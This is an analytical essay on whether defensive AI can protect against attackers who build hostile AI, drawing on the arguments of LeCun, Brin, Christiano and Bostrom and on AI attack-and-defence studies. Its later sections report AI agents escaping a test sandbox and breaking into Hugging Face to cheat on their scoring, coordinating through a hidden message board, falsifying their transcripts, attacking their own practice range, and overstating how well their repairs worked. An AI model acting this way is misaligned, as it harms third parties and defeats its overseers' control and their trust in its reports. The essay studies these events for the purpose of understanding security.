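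Bengio's version of the objection applies to a deliberate attack as much as to an accident, because the danger comes from the defender itself, regardless of who built the AI it opposes. A malicious builder arguably increases that danger. An AI that has gone wrong by accident may not seek the defender's weapons, but a builder who wants power has an obvious reason to steal them or to trick the defender into using them on somebody else.

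Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, took LeCun's narrow AI as the unserious part of the 2016 post and didn't discuss it. He objected that LeCun had answered a worry about malevolent AI, which he knew of no one holding. The concern, he wrote, was that an AI with some other goal would adopt harmful means, such as gathering power, without any ill will. He quoted Russell's explanation that a system told to optimise some variables will often push the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about.

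This is a strong objection to LeCun's reassurance about accidents, but it has almost no force against his argument about deliberate misuse. Misuse is the one scenario in which LeCun's malevolent AGI makes sense, because a malicious builder might try to make one. Muehlhauser dismissed that scenario as beside the point.

The passage from Russell is still relevant to deliberate attacks, because it applies to the defender. If a machine's only goal is to destroy a hostile AI, that goal leaves out everything else, including the safety of a hospital whose computers the hostile AI has captured. LeCun presented this single-mindedness as the defender's great strength. To make the machine safe to release, its makers would have to give it other goals as well, and it would no longer devote all its power to one.

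### How LeCun's argument has changed

In a 2024 interview, TIME asked LeCun what would happen if a human with the urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. He answered that there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as societies have police or armies. He used the same idea on a podcast that year, speaking of "my smart AI police against your rogue AI", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said there that bad people would do bad things but wouldn't have better technology than good people.

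LeCun's 2024 argument differs from his 2016 one, although he didn't present it as different. In 2016 he argued that a defender much narrower than its opponent could win with the same resources, but by 2024 he was arguing that the defender would win because it was smarter. The later argument avoids the problem of matching a specialist against a generalist, but it depends on good people continuing to have the smarter AI.

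The interviewer from TIME objected that police have a monopoly on the use of force, which they wouldn't have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons even though, in most of the country, the police have a legal monopoly on force. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. Russell had compared the protector robots to the gun lobby's ideas a little over four years earlier, and now LeCun made the same comparison himself. American police coexist with armed criminals but don't defeat them every time, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that a specialised defender always wins.

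On the podcast LeCun also described a defender that filters messages instead of hunting the hostile AI. If a hostile government built an AI to persuade Americans how to vote, he said, it would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would discard its messages like spam. Such a filter doesn't have to find the hostile AI or break into anything, so it avoids several of the difficulties a hunter faces, but it leaves the hostile AI running. When Lex Fridman suggested that nobody would ever get far ahead in this race, LeCun agreed and called it a "cat and mouse game", in which every advance brings a countermeasure. That is a more believable picture of computer security than one in which the defender always wins, but it means the attacker sometimes succeeds.

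More recently, LeCun has relied more on the claim that the threat is small. In September 2026 he argued in Paris that language models are too limited to endanger humanity (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He said in his United Nations speech that people had greatly overstated the dangers of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

LeCun was equally calm about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He thought the agents had done exactly what they were asked, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI. Better sandboxes would help developers who want to contain an AI, but they wouldn't stop a malicious builder who wants to let it out. LeCun's best remaining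 argument for that case is the one he made in 2024, that good people will have the smarter AI.

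## The argument that defenders will have more and stronger AI

Most governments, the companies that own most of the large data centres, and nearly everyone who depends on either would resist an attempt to take over their country with AI. Together they control far more computing power than an attacker could steal or rent, so their AI systems should be more numerous and more capable than the attacker's. LeCun was relying on this argument by 2024. It is better than his claim about specialists because it doesn't depend on the defending AI's design.

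The claim that defenders will have more resources is weakest against a malicious builder who runs one of those governments or companies. But most of the dispute is about whether having more resources would keep people safe. More AI might protect people well from some kinds of attack and hardly at all from others.

### LeCun's case for open models

TIME's interviewer asked LeCun how he could be sure that open models wouldn't help attackers more than defenders. LeCun cited a new RAND study that, he said, had found that current models didn't help people with bad intentions find recipes for biological weapons. He conceded that future systems were "a different story", and saw two strategies for those. Society could keep the technology secret and hope that bad people never got it, or, as he preferred, open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

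This argument assumes that most people who use open models will use them well. LeCun agreed on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are fundamentally good, and said that many who fear AI don't believe this. He also worried that without open models, a few companies would control everyone's information. He was still arguing for open models at the United Nations in 2026, in the speech that Belshaw transcribed.

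Openness does have defensive benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that it lets more researchers look for a model's flaws, though they may not find them. It also lets an organisation run a model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to another company.

Attackers and defenders get an openly released model on the same day, so any lead the defenders have must come from something else, such as better hardware, more staff or models they keep private. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

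Attackers with weaker AI can still do harm. A model that can break into a hospital's computers this year can still do so next year unless somebody has secured them. LeCun's strategy therefore requires defenders to use their better models to block the attacks that older models make possible, everywhere it matters, before attackers try them.

### Brin's rival AIs

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, would rely on many AI systems watching one another. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argues that people have only ever restrained the powerful by making them compete, with lawyers opposing lawyers and companies opposing companies. Brin (2024) repeats the comparison with lawyers and admits that this kind of accountability has worked only imperfectly.

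Brin proposes that every AI above some level of ability have a registered identity, anchored in a particular piece of computer hardware that he calls a "soul kernel". Customers and other AIs could check that identity, and would refuse to do business with any AI that lacked one. AIs that reported a rival's misconduct would earn rewards, such as more memory or processing power. Brin thinks the system could keep working after AI becomes too fast for human regulators to follow, because the watchers would improve along with the AIs they watch.

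He wants the AIs to be roughly equal in strength. An outlaw would then face many opponents about as strong as itself, and no single defender would have to be the smartest AI in the world.

The main penalty is exclusion from business, which would hurt a hostile AI that wanted to earn money or hire people. It would do much less to an AI like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which took over machines without trading with anyone. The rewards also create new reasons to cheat, since an AI could falsely report an honest competitor to gain more memory, or agree with its rivals that none of them would report the others.

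Lawyers can hold each other to account because a court decides who is right and the police enforce the decision. Brin declines to say what would serve as the court or the police for AI. He writes of the whole scheme, "I don't know that it will work," and accepts that a clever AI might forge its identity.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most precise version of this argument is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He was asking how much influence over the long-term future people would keep if some AI systems did not share their goals. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence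 as the AI, leaving the AI with about 1%.

The argument requires the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a group of people with the same resources as a hostile AI can always copy its strategy, or find an equivalent, and gain about as much from it. The name comes from game theory. In some board games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it too.

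Christiano didn't claim that the assumption always holds, and several of the ways it could fail are relevant to the case of a malicious builder. One is surprise. If the hostile AI's best plan is a single devastating first strike, everyone else's equivalent plan is to destroy the AI first, which they can't do if they don't know it exists.

Another is that the two sides may not be fighting over a fixed prize. A small game from the discussion of Christiano's post shows why this matters. Two players, A and B, each want to win:

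- A values its own victory at 3 points, B's victory at 2, and the ruin of both at 0.
- B values its own victory at 3 points and everything else at 0.

A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 points is worth 1.8 and a 50% chance is worth only 1.5. A can predict this. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to A, and passing is worth 1.2, because B would have a 60% chance of winning and A gets 2 points if B wins. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

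A had every option that B had and moved first, but it lost because it considered ruin worse than defeat. Having the same strategies available doesn't help a side that is reasonably unwilling to use them. A government that would rather give in than lose its cities is in A's position when it faces a doomsday cult.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised a different problem. People make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its users' mistakes may lose to one that pursues its goal without interference. Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would know as much as any hostile AI about which resources were worth having, and would gather them on people's behalf. He was particularly concerned that people would hand their resources to an AI that didn't share their goals, because doing so seemed wise at the time. That would reduce the defenders' 99% share without any conflict.

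### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel an attacker's gains from a given amount of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a simple version in which the balance is 3:1 if a country has to spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million on defence. Anyone who knew this ratio could tell whether the defenders' greater resources were enough.

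Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. In their example, a country that builds a wall along half its border gets almost no protection, because an attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border in 1940, partly, it seems, because of the cost, and Germany planned its attack to take advantage of the gap.

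They apply the same idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker makes effort *A* and the defenders make effort *D*, and neither exceeds *N*, the attacker should expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days. The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defenders have missed. With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

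| Defenders' effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes a fifth of the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both put little effort into finding flaws, they tend to find different ones, so more effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more effort on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in a model of ground invasions.

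The table both supports and weakens the greater-resources argument. An attacker still has an even chance of holding a zero-day when defenders put in five times the effort but find only half the flaws. If defenders find all ten, they are safe even from an attacker who matches their effort. In this model, thoroughness protects people better than a large lead does, though a large lead may make that thoroughness possible.

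The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and finding the last flaw is as easy as finding the first. The first assumption probably overstates the attacker's advantage. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defenders. The second overstates the defenders' advantage, because programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, although someone still has to write a patch and people have to install it. Many of Blaster's victims had not installed the patch.

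In some contests, the defenders never gain the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires missiles at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, and the ship fires three at each incoming missile, 0.1% of them get through. The ship will take one hit on average from 1,000 missiles and five from 5,000, even though it always fires three times as many missiles as the attacker. To prevent the hits from increasing, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably collide with one another.

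### Software and pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to make high spending favour defence:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop an attack there.
- With enough spending, defenders can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of spending, there are gaps for the attacker to exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

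Software can come close to meeting them. A correct patch closes a flaw completely and is easy to copy to a million machines. AI may even make full coverage realistic. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals to have it rewrite large bodies of code to be more secure. If an attack succeeds anyway, the owner can often disconnect the infected machines and restore the system from offline backups. Much of the damage can be undone, but some is permanent, such as the theft of secrets or the death of a patient whose hospital lost its computers.

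Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work. Their conditions look much harder to meet for these attacks, which target people's bodies, because bodies can't be updated overnight like software. Defenders have to identify the pathogen, design a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. More AI could shorten the design stage a great deal, but the other stages less. Meanwhile, an infectious disease keeps spreading, perhaps before anyone has symptoms, and deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

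Most of the defence against biological attack therefore has to happen before the release. Bengio and colleagues list preventive measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking customers' identities. For attacks that happen anyway, they list early detection networks, quarantine, contact tracing and stockpiles of medicines. Very little of this involves using one AI to counter another. An AI police force with authority over machines might catch someone asking a model for help, but it could not stop a virus that had left the laboratory.

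Attackers face obstacles too. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think most novices would still fail to get the equipment and regulated materials or to carry out the difficult procedures. Knowledge is less of an obstacle than it was when LeCun spoke to TIME. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, though producing a weapon takes much more than doing well on such a test.

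### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which greater resources hardly help. His example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom supposes that Szilard had instead discovered how to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

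Bostrom argues that secrecy would eventually fail because other physicists would have the same idea. A ban on the materials would mean giving up glass, metal or electricity. Among millions of people able to build a bomb, a few would use it out of hatred, for extortion, because of delusions or just to see what would happen. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

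Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crimes in advance or at acting together. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

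Two of Bostrom's variations are closer to the choice between software and biology. In the first, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive, because each success destroys only one place. In the second, the same team can spend the year making a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The attackers and the people trying to stop them are equally numerous and skilled in both cases, but the harm from one success can spread much further in the second.

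The easy nukes thought experiment refutes the general claim that the side with more resources must be safe, although it describes an extreme case and nothing about AI shows that the world is in one. In Bostrom's story, the governments and their supporters have nearly all the money, soldiers and scientists, but they still lose cities. A bigger arsenal doesn't help them, because a nuclear bomb can't stop another one from going off. Bostrom adds that the danger would end if technology made it reasonably affordable to stop the explosions from causing unacceptable damage. Optimists about defensive AI hope for a similar development.

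### A thousand attempts

Suppose defenders stop each attempt with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that they stop all *n* attempts is *q*^*n*:

| Attempts | Defenders stop 99% | Defenders stop 99.9% | Defenders stop 99.99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | Less than 0.01% | 0.7% | 61% |

A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts and less than a 1% chance of stopping all of 5,000. It would need to stop about 99.998% of attempts to have a 90% chance of stopping all 5,000. AI makes the bottom row of the table more relevant, because copies of an agent can make thousands of attempts cheaply.

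Actual safeguards are far from these levels. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (Bengio, 2025) says that sophisticated attackers could get past the safeguards on AI models about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the safeguards would be stopping about 93% of attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore quickly defeat a safeguard that usually works, although getting past it is only a first step towards doing harm.

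The first good reply to this calculation is that attempts aren't independent. A thousand copies of one AI may all try the same trick, so a defence that stops one will stop them all. If all 1,000 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of stopping every one is 99.9% instead of 37%. The average number of successes is still one, but there is now a one-in-a-thousand chance that every attempt succeeds. This is better for defenders if a single success would be a disaster, as with a pathogen, and worse if society could absorb scattered break-ins but not a thousand at once. Mass simultaneous success is more likely if every defender relies on the same AI model.

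Most successful attacks also aren't decisive. If only one in a hundred leads to a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 5,000 attempts rises from 0.7% to 95%. And if defenders can repair the damage from each break-in before the next one, they can tolerate a handful of failures, as companies and governments already do with cyberattacks. This is probably the best reply for software, but it is much weaker for a pathogen that needs only one release to cause a catastrophe.

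Suppose defenders also learn, studying each batch of 1,000 attempts and halving their failure rate before the next. Their chance of stopping all 5,000 rises from 0.7% to about 14%, and it stays there however long the attacks go on, because the later attempts add almost no risk. Most of the danger comes in the first batch, before the defenders have had time to learn. The calculation leaves out that attackers also learn from their failures.

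Finally, the number of attempts depends on whether attacking is profitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models a population of agents that can attack, defend, do both or do neither, and that copy whatever works for others. Attacking a defended target becomes unprofitable once the chance of successful defence exceeds 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of an attack and *b* is the reward for success. If an attack costs $1,000 and success brings $100,000, defenders have to stop more than 99% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable, or more than 99.99% if AI cuts the cost to $10.

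In the simulations, defence spread more easily when each agent interacted only with its four neighbours on a grid. Defenders then formed clusters in which attacks died out. Real computer networks are much less regular than a grid. More importantly, the model's attackers want a profit. Criminals may give up when attacks stop being profitable, but the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual aren't motivated by money.

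### Has the balance held before?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thinks fears like Bostrom's have a poor record. In two of his examples, computer security and biology, people became far better at attacking over the last century, but defenders improved as well, and attacks did not become more common relative to how much people used the technology. He expects AI may turn out the same way.

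Part of Tabarrok's evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-term trend. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), agrees that this hints at some kind of stability, but objects that deaths don't measure the offence-defence balance. That seems right, since deaths may be low because defence is strong, because there is little to gain from war, or because both sides are too afraid to start one. The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, on which very large changes can look small.

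*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* explains the stability by arguing that defenders can be expected to spend more on defence as a threat grows. It compares fears of a badly upset balance to predictions in the 2000s that the world would run out of oil and civilisation would collapse. As oil became expensive, people found more of it and used less. The argument is plausible for threats that grow gradually and do visible damage along the way, as computer crime has. It is less convincing for a threat whose first serious example is a catastrophe, because defenders would adjust too late.

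The economist Robin Hanson answered Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology is steadily making mass destruction easier, and warned that stronger government has dangers that people should weigh against the risks it is meant to prevent. His warning also applies to an AI police, because the more people fear a single successful attack, the more power they may give to whoever promises to prevent it.

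### Where greater resources would be enough

Bengio and colleagues describe the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security as "critical but dynamic", because the same AI can find flaws for attackers to exploit or defenders to repair. They don't say which side AI will favour. They think the outcome depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, which research receives funding and what standards companies apply when they release AI.

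They also identify a handicap that only defenders have. There is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, so the operator of a power grid may be reluctant to let one change its systems. An attacker, by contrast, can use a tool that fails half the time and try again. So even if well-meaning people own most of the world's AI, they may not be using it where an attack occurs.

In software, the argument would hold if defenders found and fixed flaws faster than programmers created them, if the fixes reached neglected machines too, and if essential services could recover from the attacks that still succeeded. Greater resources help with all of these, particularly if defenders can use a new model before attackers do. The argument would fail if many important machines stayed unpatched, or if one break-in could do damage that nobody could reverse, such as destroying power equipment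 that takes years to replace.

In biology, it matters much less who has the better AI once a pathogen is spreading. The argument holds only if nearly every supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders, since an attacker could otherwise go to one that doesn't, and if detection and treatment work faster than the disease spreads. Defenders may never face thousands of attempts if making a dangerous pathogen stays difficult. But if it becomes easy while vaccines still take months, a small group could defeat defenders who have almost all of the world's computing power.

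If the builder governs a country, whether defenders have more AI depends first on who owns the computers. Other countries might have more AI in total, but the people living under the builder might have almost none, and the local police, whether human or AI, would work for him.

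## What contests and incidents show about attacking and defending AI

These arguments are easiest to test in software, because researchers can give an attacking AI and a defending AI the same program and compare how they do. The attacker tries to write an exploit, which uses a flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend. The defender tries to repair the flaw without breaking the program.

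DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), the competing AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, and the cost was about $152 per task. AI has made it cheap to search for flaws, but attackers can run the same search, and the contest did not test how the defenders would do while under attack.

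### Attacking and repairing the same flaws

A model may do well on a public test because it saw the answers during training. To avoid this, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested seven AI systems on five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solutions. Four had flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a protocol variant they constructed for the test. Each system had up to three hours per task. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1 using programs they had written rather than a language model.

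| Software environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. Scores also varied a lot between AI systems. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. Qwen3.8 Max scored 0.53 for attack and zero for repair. In a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher in both environments.

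The researchers also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public, all of them mistakes in how a program handles the computer's memory:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's lead in repair could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 15.1 points. The two GPT models used the same supporting software, and GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. If that difference were typical, better models would mostly help attackers, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A model that already exploits 201 of 209 flaws also has little room to improve at attacking them.

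The scores don't measure how much easier attacking is than repairing, because attacks and repairs were graded by different criteria. On the 209 public flaws, an attack succeeded if it made the program fail in the expected way, and a repair succeeded if the program could still be built and no longer failed in that way. In the five nonpublic environments, a repair also had to preserve the program's intended function, and each task had its own rules for partial credit. Half of an exploit and half of a repair might both score 0.5, even though half of a repair may protect nobody.

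A repair can also stop the exploit it was first tested against and still leave the software open to another. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 periods of testing in which a defender had stopped the original exploit and nobody changed the software between tests. Another exploit worked in 92 of them, or 18%. Some periods covered unfinished repairs, and many came from the same working sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. But unless a defender has a machine-checked proof that the program is secure, stopping the known attack is weak evidence that the next one will fail.

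Defenders did much worse when the attacker could respond. In each of 117 rounds, a defending agent changed the code, and then an attacking agent that could read the changes attacked. The attacker won 115 rounds, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the defender's patch broke the program. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail. In one of them, the patch stopped the original exploit until the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. We don't know how many of the other 114 defeats happened that way and how many happened because the patch broke the program.

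The defending agents were also poor judges of their own work. In the nonpublic environments, nine of the 12 repairs that agents claimed to have finished had earned less than full marks. Heldt and colleagues don't conclude that the agents were lying, but even if they weren't, an organisation that relied on its AI's own reports would often think it was safe when it wasn't.

### Matches between AI teams

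In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, the attacker and the defender mostly worked separately. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time, in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent attacking the opponent's machine and another defending its own, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

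Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) repaired at least one flaw, and 13 (28.3%) broke into the opponent's machine. By that measure defenders did better, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. But a machine can have several flaws, so repairing one may not secure it. The defending agents also often interrupted the services they were protecting, for example by changing remote-login settings that had nothing wrong with them. Eleven teams (23.9%) repaired a flaw and kept every service running. Seven of those teams (15.2% of all teams) also kept the opponent out.

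The defenders' lead disappears on these stricter measures, and Balassone and colleagues describe the two sides as close to equal. The contest was too small to show that they are, since the 95% interval for the difference between the break-in rate and the strictest measure of defence runs from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'.

The strictest measure is also a little misleading. Attackers entered only 13 of the 46 machines. Two-thirds of the teams without a complete defence were never broken into. They fell short because they had either repaired nothing or disrupted one of their own services. Many attackers ran out of time, and a real attacker would rarely have to stop after 15 minutes.

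The defending agents started with full control of their machines, while the attackers started with only their target's address. People also had to step in when agents lost track of their task. Several of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software that they used in the study and urge defenders to adopt.

### Defending a whole network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers used several cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate a real organisation's computers. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network of six machines and another of 30, with an hour for each attempt. It had to collect "flags", pieces of data hidden on the machines that prove an attacker got in.

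| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine helped little, because the attacker used the same flaw on the machine next to it. Defending the whole network stopped the attacker completely, and a single agent controlling every machine did this for less than $7 a session.

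However, in the larger network, the defenders got their perfect result by making every server unreachable, which shut out legitimate users as well as the attacker. The scoring didn't penalise this. In the Hack The Box matches, where interruptions did count, 14 of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw failed to keep their services running.

The researchers then ran two harder exercises from a company that trains governments and armed forces. Without a defender, Claude Opus 4.6 took over both networks. The defending agents had maps of the networks, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start.

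In the first, which imitated a technology company, a defender running on the same model slowed the attack from about four hours to 12 and reduced the number of captured machines from 11 to six. It still lost control of the system that manages everyone's accounts. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands, including the new passwords. The attacker read them there.

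In the second exercise, which simulated a health-care provider and a government agency, the defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get back in and captured nothing.

A smaller model, designed to run on an organisation's own computers, also defended both networks. On the first network, it detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for the larger model. But it changed none of the staff passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker captured 11 machines, as many as with no defender. On the second, the attacker captured nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

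Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their summary that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out the agents that guarded a single machine and the smaller model's defeat. The two harder exercises had only one run per combination of network and defending model. The results are encouraging for a defender that knows the network and prepares before the attack, but a defender taken by surprise might do much worse.

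During development, attacking agents that couldn't make progress sometimes targeted the practice range itself, including the defender's computer. The researchers had to tell them to stay within the exercise, which a malicious developer would have no reason to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, from the defenders' side

Hugging Face had no head start when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. OpenAI was giving the agents a hacking test and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in using exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws.

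Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

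AI helped Hugging Face notice the agents, but only after they had done a lot. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company used a language model to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. The company's later reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The main intrusion took place over a weekend. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

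Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models on its site. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the delay was due to slow human response, which a better detector wouldn't have fixed.

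Most of the agents' actions had failed, according to Fortune (2026), so to work out what had happened, investigators had to separate the few that mattered from the failures and decoys. Hugging Face gave the records to its own AI agents, which did in hours what the company says would usually take days.

Safety filters on commercial models had blocked this work, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from going to another company. Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models, and it stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

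The episode complicates the debate about open models. Hugging Face needed one because no other company could make the model refuse requests, and a malicious builder might need one for the same reason.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, which were running on its own computers. OpenAI reports that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal software server. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route.

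Even then, OpenAI learned partly from the victim, Hugging Face, that it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had stolen them, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

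OpenAI's clean-up also shows how hard it is to remove every trace of an attack, even for a company searching its own computers for its own models. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

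The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They didn't examine OpenAI's response, so the account of it here comes from the company.

The agents also held back in ways that a hostile AI might not. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face might have had far more to recover from if the agents had tried to do damage.

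### Organisations that update slowly

Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff, its own AI models and the hardware to run them. Most organisations have much less. Once a developer has written a patch, every organisation that uses the software has to hear about it, test it on its own systems and find a time to install it, which is difficult for places like hospitals that can't restart their equipment whenever they like.

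AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer needs 30 days to write a patch and a typical customer needs another 60 to install it, leaving the customer exposed for 90 days. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the customer is still exposed for 61 days, about a third less. Faster patches would help little if customers install them slowly.

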